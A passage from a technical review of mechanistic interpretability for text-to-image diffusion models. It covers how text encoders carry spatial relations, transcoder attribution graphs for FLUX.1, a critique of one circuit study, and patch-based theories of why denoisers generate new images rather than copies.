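With T5, the attention synopsis showed no clear relation head. The team then hid one word at a time from the denoiser. Hiding the relation word had little effect. Hiding the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15 per cent, and hiding the second lowered shape, colour-binding and relation accuracy by 50 per cent. T5 had already mixed information from the whole sentence into each word's vector, so in "red square is above blue circle" the denoiser could get "above" from the vector for "circle".

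To isolate that information, the researchers modelled the second shape word's vector as a sum of parts for its own shape, its colour, the first shape and the relation. The relation accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in T5's output and 21 per cent after the denoiser's first processing of the text. They could then edit the relation inside the word "square" by computing

v′ = v − r_lower-left + 3 r_lower-right,

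where v is the word's vector and each r is the part for one relation. The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours. The paper shows this in example pictures. The relation part is therefore causal, though the factor of 3 suggests that the edit had to overcome traces of the old relation in other words.

The team could also use the relation parts to search for heads without generating any pictures. For every head, they computed the query-key product between the position vectors and each relation part, and compared the resulting map with an ideal gradient in the correct direction. This search found head L3H7, which has much the same function as L2H8 but takes the relation from the second shape word.

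The two circuits work about equally well on captions like those in training, but not when the wording changes. Adding "the" before the second object gave these results for the largest networks:

| Text vectors | Relation accuracy, usual wording | With "the" before the second object |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with word order | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| T5 | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| CLIP | 75.9% | 78.2% |

The T5 network still drew the right shapes in the right colours. But "the" changes T5's vector for the second shape word, and part of that change lies along the directions that represent relations. Averaged over all eight relations, the first object ended up 34 pixels to the left of the second on a canvas 128 pixels wide. With the usual wording, this average was less than one pixel. Reversing the sentence or using synonyms for the colours also greatly reduced relation accuracy.

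Wang, Fan and Pan attribute the brittleness to reading the object and its relation from the same word. This explanation is incomplete, because a smaller CLIP network also depended mainly on the second shape word and hardly at all on the relation word, yet CLIP networks of both sizes performed well on prompts with "the". The problem must also depend on how T5 represents the sentence, and perhaps on the narrow training captions, which never had "the" directly before a shape. More varied captions might teach the denoiser to ignore the change.

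### Do large models work this way?

The evidence from a model trained on real pictures is limited. Wang, Fan and Pan tested PixArt-Sigma, a text-to-image model that also uses T5, on 30 pairs of objects. Accuracy was usable for only eight pairs, partly because the model tends to put some objects on a particular side whatever the prompt. For the best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", hiding words showed that the spatial information was mostly in the relation word, with some in the nouns. This differs from the small T5 network, which hardly needed the relation word. The weight-based search also found three candidate heads in PixArt-Sigma, but the team does not report ablating them.

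Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, give a further reason to doubt that large transformers depend on T5 to work out relations. They replaced each word's vector with its average over unrelated sentences in which the word had the same position. The average keeps the word's meaning and position but removes information about the rest of the prompt. For Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, a vision-language model judged the pictures made from these averages at least as faithful to the prompt as the originals in about 65 per cent of cases or more on most benchmarks. It judged the originals at least as faithful as the new pictures in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. For SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1, which both use U-Nets, the new pictures were at least as faithful as the originals in only 4 per cent and 0.2 per cent of cases.

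The transformers must therefore be able to work out much of the sentence's structure themselves, as the random-vector network did. They did worse on long prompts and on prompts for pictures containing written text. A tie also counts as success, even if both pictures are wrong.

Spingarn and colleagues repeated the comparison on the two-shape task with T5, where the transformer reached 68 per cent and a U-Net 26. This seems to conflict with the finding that a T5 network takes the relation from the second shape word, since the averaged vector no longer contains it. But the network may also be able to use the relation word itself. Hiding that word showed only that the network doesn't need it when the sentence is also encoded elsewhere.

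Text encoders may also mix words less than the two-shape experiments suggest. *Follow the Flow* (2025) patched individual word vectors and found that the vector for "dog" in "a green dog" contained no visual information about green. There were exceptions, such as "a pool by a table", where the vector for "pool" came to represent a pool table. Usually, though, the denoiser has to connect a colour to its object.

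A prompt can affect the image even more indirectly. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Qwen-Image, whose text encoder is a vision-language model built for chat. Every prompt therefore ends with five fixed formatting tokens. For the prompt "An apple", 23 per cent of the attention from image positions went to these tokens and only 2 per cent to the prompt itself. The formatting tokens contain almost no information about the prompt when they enter the denoiser. Replacing them with an average over 100 other prompts usually left the picture nearly unchanged.

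To find out where the formatting tokens get their information, the team blocked some of these tokens' attention in a version of the model that generates a picture in one step. The apple still appeared when the tokens could not attend to the prompt, but it disappeared when they could not attend to the image positions, once the block covered the first two layers. The object's identity therefore seems to pass from the prompt to the image in the first layer, from the image to the formatting tokens in the second, and back to the image later. Mazur and colleagues use feature graphs to trace links between the text and image streams of FLUX.1 in finer detail.

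Li and colleagues also found that attention to the prompt is a poor guide to a head's importance. When they switched off 288 of the model's 1,440 heads for the last 80 per cent of the steps, the GenEval score fell from 76.1 to only 75.5 if the heads were those that attended most to the prompt, but to 51.3 if they were chosen at random. So a head can have a clear map for "apple" and contribute little to the picture at those steps. The same heads could still matter in the first fifth of the steps, which the team left untouched because that is when the model settles what the object will be.

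## Can the computation of a diffusion model be traced from feature to feature?

An attention map shows which words an image position draws on, but attention is only half of each block in a diffusion transformer. The other half is a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Tracing how the word "cat" leads to a pair of eyes in the picture means following the computation through the MLPs too. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur and colleagues did this for part of FLUX.1 by replacing the MLPs with transcoders, which other researchers had developed for language models.

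### Why features are hard to follow through an MLP

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (its neurons), and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Suppose a neuron outputs its total input if the total is positive and zero otherwise, and a "whiskers" feature contributes 2 to that total. If everything else contributes −3, the neuron outputs 0 with or without the feature. If everything else contributes 1, the feature raises the output from 1 to 3.

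A sparse autoencoder can find features on both sides of an MLP, but each feature usually involves many of the MLP's nonlinear neurons. Methods such as patching can measure the connection between two features on one input, but the result may not hold for other inputs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. Patching on one sentence would not reveal whether English surnames also activate the later feature.

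Their solution was to train a transcoder to imitate the MLP. For an input x it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec,

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

so that few of the features in z are active at once. Each feature i has an encoder vector eᵢ, a row of W_enc that determines when it is active, and a decoder vector dᵢ, a column of W_dec that it adds to the output. Its direct contribution to feature j in a later layer is

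zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ).

The dot product depends only on the weights. If it is 0.5 and feature i has an activation of 3, feature i adds 1.5 to feature j's input, whatever the rest of the text contains. The computation is still nonlinear, because feature j becomes active only if its total input is positive, but the nonlinearity now applies to one nameable feature at a time.

However, the trace describes the transcoder, which only approximates the MLP. Transcoder features seem no harder to understand than those of a sparse autoencoder. In a blind comparison on a language model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse-autoencoder features.

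### Transcoders for FLUX.1

Mazur and colleagues worked mainly on FLUX.1 schnell, which generates a picture in four steps. In its first 19 blocks, text and image form two streams with separate weights, which exchange information only through attention. Another 38 blocks then process both streams together. The team trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks. Each transcoder describes vectors of 3,072 numbers with a dictionary of 49,152 features.

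The team gave each transcoder the denoising step, as *TIDE* did for sparse autoencoders. This made almost no difference in the image stream. In the text stream, it halved the error at layer 6 and, at layer 12, reduced the number of active features needed for the same error from 109 to 23. One might have expected the image stream to benefit more, since the image changes from noise to a picture.

Image features become more abstract with depth. At layer 6, they respond to vertical edges, red regions or the boundary between red and blue areas. Layer 12 has features for cat eyes, hands gripping objects, reflections and the edges of shadows. One feature at layer 18 marks the surface on which objects will stand and is most active at the first step. Most of the text features examined at layer 6 respond to recognisable words or phrases, but by layer 18 many respond only to the token that ends the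 prompt. The team chose these examples from the features that scored highest for strong and reasonably frequent activation, so the examples may not be typical of the dictionary.

At equal sparsity, the transcoders were as accurate as sparse autoencoders or slightly better. When they replaced all 32 MLPs at once, the compressed images had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The replacement preserved composition and style but changed textures and small objects. For language models, an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that a similar replacement gave the same output as the original model in about half of cases.

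### From one feature back to its causes

A similarity of 0.78 is too low for an exact explanation, so the team built a corrected model for each prompt and denoising step. They ran FLUX.1 once, stored its activations, and made three changes:

- Each transcoder's output gets a fixed correction equal to its error on this input.
- The attention weights stay at their stored values, although the content that attention moves can still vary.
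- The divisor in each normalisation step also stays fixed.

On this input, the corrected model produces the same output as FLUX.1, apart from rounding. As long as the same features stay active, it is also linear, so a target feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier sources. The contribution, or attribution, of a source feature with activation z and decoder vector d is

A = z × [(g ⊙ gate) · d].

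Here g measures how much the target's input changes when the stream changes at the source's position, and "gate" is a list of factors that FLUX.1 multiplies the MLP's output by, entry by entry (⊙). The expression in square brackets is the virtual weight. Suppose the target is a "cat eyes" feature and the sources are as follows.

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
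| "cat" in the text stream | 4 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| "fur" in the image stream | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| "dog" in the text stream | 1 | −2 | −2.0 |
| Transcoder errors | – | – | 1.0 |
| Prompt and noisy image | – | – | 0.5 |

The attributions add up to 7. If the constant terms come to −3, the target's input is 4 and the feature is active. The team explains this input rather than the activation, so they can also ask why a feature stayed off.

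The virtual weight is less general here than in the simple case of two transcoder features, because it depends on g. That term includes the attention weights for this prompt, so the virtual weight changes with the prompt. DifFRACT can show that "cat" supports "cat eyes" in one picture, but a researcher has to trace more pictures to find out whether this usually happens.

One backward pass, which computes g at every layer and position, gives all the sources of one feature. Each source has its own sources, and there are far too many to trace. The team therefore expands the graph greedily. They score each newly found feature by the strength of its connections to features already traced, giving more weight to connections that matter for the target. They trace the 50 highest-scoring features and repeat until they have used 1,000 backward passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one Nvidia H100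 processor. An error term collects the contributions of features that the search found but did not trace.

Raw graphs for image features have a median of about 10,000 nodes, because each feature counts as a separate node at every position. Merging the positions leaves about 900. Pruning then keeps the features that account for 80 per cent of the influence within each stream, and the connections that account for 98 per cent of the remaining influence. The median pruned graph still has 310 nodes and about 16,000 connections, too many to read in full, so the team inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each graph and grouped similar features together.

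The team tested whether the graphs describe the original FLUX.1 by removing the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs, one at a time, and measuring how the other features changed. The predicted and actual effects had an average rank correlation of 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. For comparison, the team cites 0.72 from a related test on a language model. The graphs therefore predict fairly well which connections are strong, though a single connection can easily be wrong.

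### How the prompt's influence changes over the steps

The team traced 20 image features at each of the four steps and repeated the analysis on two models that take more steps, FLUX.1 dev (50 steps) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium (40 steps). The table shows the percentage of attribution that came from the text stream at matching noise levels, where 1 is pure noise.

| Model | Noise 1 | Noise 0.75 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.25 |
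|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | 89.9 | 28.6 | 11.1 | 5.4 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 77.9 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium | 91.5 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 36.1 |

In FLUX.1 schnell, most of the fall comes between the first and second steps. FLUX.1 dev starts lower mainly because six of its 20 target features were barely active in pure noise. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the text stream matters for longer. At the start, about half of all attribution comes directly from the encoded prompt rather than from features. Its graphs are the least complete of the three.

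An intervention in FLUX.1 schnell confirmed the pattern. The test used 12 prompts that mentioned a cat, with three seeds each. Suppressing the text features for "cat" at the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2 per cent of pictures, while suppressing them at the last two steps removed it from none.

In the experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.4, late interventions may have failed only because the U-Net's shortcuts bypassed them. FLUX.1 has no such shortcuts, and a late intervention still failed there, but it was made in the text stream, which the model hardly uses by then. Suppressing cat features in the image stream at the last two steps would be a better test of whether the cat is already fixed.

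The prompt's total influence on the finished picture is much larger than its 5.4 per cent share at the last step. Each graph covers one denoising step and treats the noisy picture at the start of that step as given. By the fourth step, that picture already contains a cat because of the prompt's effect on earlier steps, but the graph counts this as image information.

### Features that hold others down

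In the graph of a cat feature, the team found a text feature that is most active on the word "dog" and has many negative connections. They guessed that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs, and tested this on 12 scenes with three seeds each:

- Reversing this feature alone, by multiplying its activation by −60, never produced a cat.
- Suppressing the ordinary dog features at the same strength removed the dog from 29 of 36 pictures, but a cat appeared in only one.
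- Doing both, at −20 for the dog features and −30 for the suppressor, turned the dog into a cat in 36.1 per cent of pictures.

The result suggests that a cat appears only when the dog features are weakened and the suppression of cats is removed. However, the combined test also weakened the dog features less, at −20 instead of −60, so it does not isolate the suppressor's effect, as Mazur and colleagues acknowledge. Perhaps −60 damages the animal too much for anything to replace it, while −20 leaves a four-legged shape that can become a cat. Testing the dog features alone at −20 would settle this.

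The result was cleaner for the prompt "a bat", which produced a flying animal with all five seeds. The graph also contained features active on words such as "batter" and "glove", and amplifying them made baseball appear in 33 per cent of pictures at a strength of 30 and in 70 per cent at 100. So the graph had revealed a second meaning of the prompt that was not visible in the original pictures.

The experiment on reflections is probably the best test of the graphs themselves, because it included a control. Suppressing a layer-12 feature for reflections removed them but often deformed the water. That feature's graph had one dominant source, a similar feature in layer 11. When the team suppressed the layer-11 feature instead, the water's surface stayed intact in 38 of the 44 pictures whose reflection weakened or vanished, compared with 18 of 48 for the layer-12 feature. As a control, the team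 suppressed two other layer-11 features that ranked far lower in the graph, and none of the 85 pictures changed. One person labelled these pictures. When a vision-language model was used instead, the difference between the layer-11 and layer-12 features was smaller but in the same direction.

Some graphs also help explain why a prompt fails. Given "a room without a cat", FLUX.1 usually draws a cat. A text feature for emptiness is active on "without", but amplifying it and related features removed the cat from only 12.5 per cent of pictures, compared with 8.75 per cent with no intervention. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from every picture. The team concludes that the model understands the negation but fails to pass it to the image stream. The second claim is well supported, but a feature that responds to both "empty" and "without" is thin evidence of understanding,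 because it could simply reflect that the two words occur in similar sentences.

Counting fails differently. The prompt "five apples" activates text features for every number from two to eight. The team amplified the features for one number at a time in prompts that asked for five objects. Amplifying larger numbers produced more objects, but not the right amount. Amplifying "four" gave an average of 5.5 objects and "five" gave 6.4, compared with 5.3 without amplification.

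### White stop signs and blue strawberries

FLUX.1 tends to draw a red stop sign when asked for a white one. In the graph of an image feature for red, text features that associate stop signs with red raise that feature's input, and features for "white" lower it, usually by less. Suppressing the red feature alone produced the requested colour in a minority of pictures. Suppressing three of the associated text features as well produced it with at least 26 of 30 seeds on each of three prompts.

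Four features might have a larger effect than one simply because there are more of them, so the team compared several ways of choosing the other three. They used the original three prompts and five new ones, with 30 seeds per prompt. The figures are percentages of pictures.

| How the companions were chosen | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
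| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| From the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The difference between the graph (82.1 per cent) and co-activation (76.7 per cent) is not statistically significant. The team therefore relies on the lower rate of destroyed objects. This difference is also uncertain, because one person labelled the pictures and an evaluation with a vision-language model gave a gap of only 2.5 points, which was not significant.

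Almost all the damage behind this average came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate". Intervening on the graph's features destroyed the strawberry with all 30 seeds, but destroyed only three objects across the other seven prompts. Red is presumably a large part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so removing the association with red also removes the strawberry.

The results on the other two models favour the graph more clearly. The team used only pictures that were red without an intervention, and a vision-language model labelled them. On FLUX.1 dev, the graph's features gave the requested colour in 81.9 per cent of cases and destroyed 7.2 per cent of objects, compared with 62.7 and 31.3 per cent for co-activation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the graph's features gave the requested colour in 65.7 per cent of cases, compared with 41.4 per cent for co-activation. They destroyed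 fewer objects than co-activation did, but the rate was still 33.3 per cent, compared with 57.6 per cent, which is far from precise control.

All these colour tests multiplied activations by −80. An attribution predicts the effect of removing a feature's normal contribution, which corresponds to multiplying by 0. At −80 the network processes activations it would never produce by itself, so the linear approximation may no longer hold. The colour tests show that the graphs are useful for finding features that affect the picture, but the ablation test, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.55, is better evidence that the graphs describe the network's normal operation.

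### What the graphs leave out

A DifFRACT graph ends at one feature, at one position and one step, in the first 16 blocks, whereas the graphs in the Transformer Circuits Thread's language-model work end at the model's output, the scores for the next token. DifFRACT's graphs do not cover the three remaining two-stream blocks or the 38 blocks after them, which lie between that feature and the diffusion model's output. The team can observe that suppressing a feature changes the picture, but cannot trace how.

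A graph is incomplete even for its own target. When the target is a text feature, the features in the pruned graph account for 84 per cent of its input, excluding constant terms. When the target is an image feature, they account for only 46 per cent. Another 30 per cent comes from error terms, 12 per cent directly from the prompt and the noisy image, and the rest from connections that the thresholds or the pruning removed.

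DifFRACT takes the attention weights as given, and its graph can't show how a word like "left" leads to a position in the picture. On the prompt "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph of a red feature contains text features for "left". When the house and the car swap places in the prompt, it contains features for "right" instead. Strengthening the "right" features while suppressing the "left" ones put the red object in the right half of 85 per cent of pictures. But the team found no clear spatial features in the image stream. In the small transformers trained on two shapes, the attention weights explained how the words determined the positions.

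### A looser meaning of "circuit"

A year before DifFRACT, Roy (2025), who was also first author on the VAE studies, described his *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* as a circuit-level analysis. He compared how a diffusion model with 262 million parameters processes 2,000 photographs from CelebA and 2,000 artificial faces, which a program drew with controlled attributes such as glasses and hair colour. His main finding was that real faces need more complex circuits, with a complexity ratio of 1.084.

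That ratio comes from only one of the four noise levels Roy tested. At the two noisiest levels the ratio was 0.966 and 0.979, so the artificial faces had the higher score. In a later version of the paper, Roy repeated the training with five random seeds and got a ratio of 1.01 ± 0.11, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.10, so there is no reliable difference between the two kinds of face. The first version had reported p < 0.001, presumably because it measured variation between images rather than between trained networks.

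It is also unclear what a difference would have meant. Roy measures the complexity of a layer's features as

C = standard deviation × range × sparsity

of its activations. Doubling all the activations and halving the weights that the next layer applies to them would leave the network's output unchanged, but C would be four times as large.

The paper assigns functions such as "edge detection" and "semantic integration" to attention heads, and supports these labels with the entropy of each head's attention weights. Entropy measures only how widely a head spreads its attention, so a head that divides its attention equally between two positions has an entropy of 1 bit whether those positions contain the edge of a face or a pair of eyes. The heads labelled "edge detection" and "texture analysis" have nearly the same entropy, 3.18 ± 0.12 and 3.09 ± 0.18.

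The ablations are causal tests, but they remove whole groups of layers. Removing the middle layers raised the denoising error by 153.8 per cent, and removing the early encoder layers raised it by 23.5 per cent. The middle of the network therefore matters a great deal for removing noise from faces, but the ablations don't identify a task that those layers perform or a connection between two components. By contrast, *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers* reports that switching off a single head lowered spatial accuracy from 84 to 35 per cent.

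Roy's paper is better read as a profile of activity across layers and heads, since he did not find a circuit of the kind known from GPT-2. DifFRACT traces connections and tests some of them, but its graphs cover only part of the computation from prompt to image.

Roy's decision to retrain with new seeds is still worth copying, because sparse dictionaries can differ considerably between training runs, and Mazur and colleagues trained their transcoders only once for each model. Their results on timing and colour held up, at least in direction, with new dictionaries on two other models. But nobody has yet shown that a second set of transcoders for FLUX.1 schnell would contain the same "dog" feature that suppresses cats.

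## By what rule does a denoiser make new images instead of copies?

Transcoders and attention maps describe the parts of a denoiser. Other research tries to write down the function the whole network uses to estimate a clean image from a noisy one. This is realistic because the training objective of a diffusion model has an exact solution, which researchers can compute from the training images without a network. But a model that followed this solution would only reproduce its training images.

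### The ideal denoiser

From a noisy image y = a·x + s·ε, the network learns to estimate the clean image x with the smallest squared error. The best estimate is the average of all the images that could have produced y, weighted by how probable each one is. With N training images x₁, …, x_N, this gives

x̂(y) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−‖y − a·xᵢ‖² / 2s²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − a·xⱼ‖² / 2s²).

Suppose each "image" is a single number, the training set contains only −1 and +1, and a = 1. If the noisy value is 0.5 and the noise level s is 1, the weights are 0.27 for −1 and 0.73 for +1, so the estimate is about 0.46. If s is 0.3 instead, +1 is about 67,000 times as probable as −1, and the estimate is practically 1.

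We can generate a sample from 0.5 in two steps by lowering the noise level from 1 to 0.3 and then to 0. The first step keeps 30 per cent of the estimated noise and moves the value to 0.46 + 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.46), or about 0.47. The estimate there is again practically 1, so the second step ends at +1. If the noise level falls in many small steps, every positive starting value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1, so no sample ends at 0.6.

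The same happens with real images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe it as a feedback loop in which a training image receives more weight as the sample gets closer to it, and so attracts the sample more strongly. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, added a little noise to photographs from outside the training set. The ideal denoiser replaced each photograph with the nearest training image, while a trained network kept the photograph's coarse structure.

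Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, point out that memorising the training data is compatible with handling new data in supervised learning, but not in diffusion models. A classifier can give the right label for every training photograph and still do well on new ones, whereas a diffusion model that fits its training set perfectly can only reproduce those images. A useful diffusion model must therefore fall short of its training objective in some systematic way.

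### Two training sets, one function

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, found that networks fall short of the training objective in much the same way. They trained two U-Nets on sets of celebrity faces with no images in common, then gave both networks the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images per set, each network reproduced faces from its own set. With 1,000, each produced distorted versions of its training faces. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, which did not resemble any image in either set.

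The two networks did not always agree. In at least one case they started from the same noise and diverged about halfway through. But their agreement is too close to come from random error, which would differ between the networks. The function they share must come from their shared design and training and from the general statistics of faces.

To describe this function, the team measured how a small change in each input pixel affects each output pixel. For a given noisy image y, this yields a set of perpendicular patterns e₁, e₂, … such that the network's output is

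f(y) = Σₖ λₖ (y · eₖ) eₖ.

The network therefore keeps a share λₖ of each pattern and discards the rest as noise. The best share depends on the ratio of signal to noise, as it does for the waves that make up a picture. For a pattern with strength c in the clean image, the best share is c²/(c² + s²).

The patterns differ from image to image. In a face, they are ripples that run along contours and across smooth areas, and the network keeps less of the finer ones. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. They suit photographs, so a network might have learned them from the data. To check, the team trained a network on pictures of disks that varied in only five ways: horizontal and vertical position, size, and the brightness of the disk and of the background. At low noise, the best denoiser would keep only five patterns. The network kept these five but also kept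 some ripples along the disk's edge and in the background, so it left in noise it should have removed.

This is good evidence that convolutional networks have a built-in preference for ripples. The preference probably does not extend to other designs, because *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found it in convolutional U-Nets but not in diffusion transformers. The ripples also describe a network only after training, and they do not predict which image it will generate.

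### Mosaics of patches

Kamb and Ganguli derived a formula that does. They worked out the best possible denoiser under two restrictions that convolutional networks impose. The first is locality, which means that each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The second is translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so a patch gets the same treatment wherever it is. Under both restrictions, the best estimate for pixel q is

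x̂(q) = Σₚ wₚ(q) · (centre pixel of p), with wₚ(q) proportional to exp(−‖y_q − a·p‖² / 2s²),

where y_q is the noisy patch around q and p runs over every patch of that size in the training images. This is the ideal denoiser again, but it works on patches and makes a separate choice at every pixel. One part of the picture can approach a patch from a photograph of a cat while a distant part approaches one from a photograph of a truck.

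The simplest case has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The ideal denoiser can generate only those two images. The local formula can generate any picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 by 3 patch around it. A picture with a black half and a white half qualifies, because a pixel at a straight border shares its colour with at least six of the nine pixels in its patch, counting itself, but a single black pixel on a white background does not. The number of pictures the formula can generate grows exponentially with image size. Equivariance without locality would add only shifted copies of whole training images.

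The formula needs a patch size for each denoising step, and Kamb and Ganguli calibrated these sizes on trained networks. The patches were large at the start of generation and less than about five pixels wide towards the end. The small late patches explain why both the networks and the formula produced trousers with three legs, a familiar fault in generated images. Late in the process, the pixels on one side of the trousers cannot depend on how many legs have formed on the other side.

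To test the formula, the team gave it the same starting noise as a trained network and compared the two finished images. The table shows the median r², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than the average pixel value. The ResNet is a convolutional network in which each output pixel can depend on at most a 17 by 17 patch of input pixels.

| Dataset | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
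| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.95 for CIFAR-10, so the second decimal is not very reliable. For the U-Net on faces, the best fit came from a version without equivariance, which compares each patch only with training patches from the same position. That U-Net can determine a pixel's position from the whole image, and position is informative when eyes and mouths are always in similar places.

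These results are impressive for a formula with one adjustable number per step. They show what the networks compute, but not which units or circuits compute it. The formula compares every noisy patch with every patch in the training set. A trained network has no copy of that set, so it must reach a similar answer through its weights. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) has since derived a similar patch-matching rule for diffusion models that work with discrete values.

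Self-attention breaks the assumption of locality because it lets distant positions exchange information. On CIFAR-10, the formula predicted the images from a self-attention U-Net with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. In the largest group of images, the network's output looked like a recognisable object cut out of the formula's mosaic, with a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli left a full theory of attention to future work.

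### Does locality come from the network or from the photographs?

Lukoianov and colleagues accept that denoisers are local but dispute the reason. They argue that networks learn locality from the correlations between pixels in the training data. A U-Net's output pixel can usually depend on the entire image, and every patch in a diffusion transformer can attend to every other, yet both architectures generate new images.

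Their starting point is the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that uses only weighted sums of pixels. It splits an image into the principal components of the dataset and keeps a share

λ²/(λ² + s²)

of each, where λ² is the variance of that component. This is the same rule that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found, except that the patterns are fixed for the whole dataset.

A two-pixel example shows how locality can follow from correlation. Suppose each pixel has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. When the noise variance is 1, the best estimate of the first pixel gives its own noisy value a weight of 0.37 and its neighbour's a weight of 0.28. When the noise variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero at any noise level. In most photographs, nearby pixels are highly correlated and distant ones much less so. A denoiser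 that exploits these correlations will therefore use a neighbourhood that shrinks as the noise falls, even if nothing in its design requires that.

Lukoianov and colleagues measured how strongly each output pixel depended on each input pixel. On CIFAR-10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer had similar maps, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. On centred faces, the maps varied in shape with the pixel's position and reflected correlations across the face, such as those between the two eyes, instead of forming compact patches.

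In one test, the team added a faint "W" to every CIFAR-10 image, in the same place but in a random colour, so that all the pixels in the "W" were correlated. They then trained a new U-Net on these images, and its dependence map took the shape of a "W" at low noise levels. A convolutional network can evidently learn to use distant pixels if they are correlated in the training data.

They also built a new formula that replaces the square patches with the pixels that matter most to the Wiener filter. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) later reimplemented the competing formulas and compared them with another network, NCSN++. They included their own earlier method from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, which takes its patch shapes from a trained network. The table gives r² on CIFAR-10, with the first column of figures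 from Lukoianov and colleagues and the second from Niedoba and colleagues.

| Predictor | U-Net without attention | NCSN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| Square patches (locality and equivariance) | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Patches measured from a network | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Patches from data correlations | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Another trained network | 0.85 | 0.93 |

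The square patches did much worse here than the 0.90 that Kamb and Ganguli reported. The networks and the calibration differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the high scores don't carry over to every U-Net. Correlation-based patches don't always do better than square ones, either. On NCSN++ they scored 0.69 for faces and 0.38 for animals, while square patches without equivariance scored 0.72 and 0.60. The Wiener filter cannot make the sharp choices between patches that produce a mosaic, yet it has a higher r² on CIFAR-10 than any of these formulas, although two of them have a lower squared error. Niedoba and colleagues raised their own method's score from 0.67 to 0.73 by weighting pixels differently, and to 0.76 by also adding generated images to the training set from which it takes patches. But a second network still predicts NCSN++'s output far better than any formula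 does.

A high r² can therefore come largely from getting the broad colours and shapes right, and comparing r² values won't show where locality comes from. Experiments that vary the network or the data are more informative.

In one of these, which predates the dispute, Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of 100,000 faces in the same random way. This preserved all the correlations but moved them to different positions. The Wiener filter would have done as well on these images as on ordinary faces, but the convolutional network did far worse. Its design must therefore favour nearby pixels, although the "W" experiment shows that this preference can be overcome.

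*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) instead varied the number of pooling layers in the network, which shrink the image and so widen the area that each output pixel depends on. The model copied its training images when this area was too large and produced distorted pictures when it was too small. Some convolutional, local denoisers still produced copies or blurred images. The paper concludes that neither the data nor locality alone can explain why diffusion models produce new images.

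However, Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, found that early in training the local formula also works for networks without a strong built-in preference for nearby pixels. They trained U-Nets with self-attention and diffusion transformers on four datasets. After 10 to 30 passes through the training data, the formula predicted individual images with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93. The match then slowly declined as training continued. Convolution is therefore not necessary for a network to learn something close to the local rule.

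The same paper explains why restricting what each pixel depends on prevents copying. A noisy patch carries I nats of information about the image it came from, and identifying one of N training images takes ln N nats, or 10.8 for 50,000 images. A patch that carries 3 nats cuts the number of candidates by a factor of about 20, so the formula averages over the equivalent of 2,500 images. A patch that carries more than 10.8 nats identifies a single training image, and the formula copies that image's pixel. Copying therefore begins at the patch size where I = ln N.

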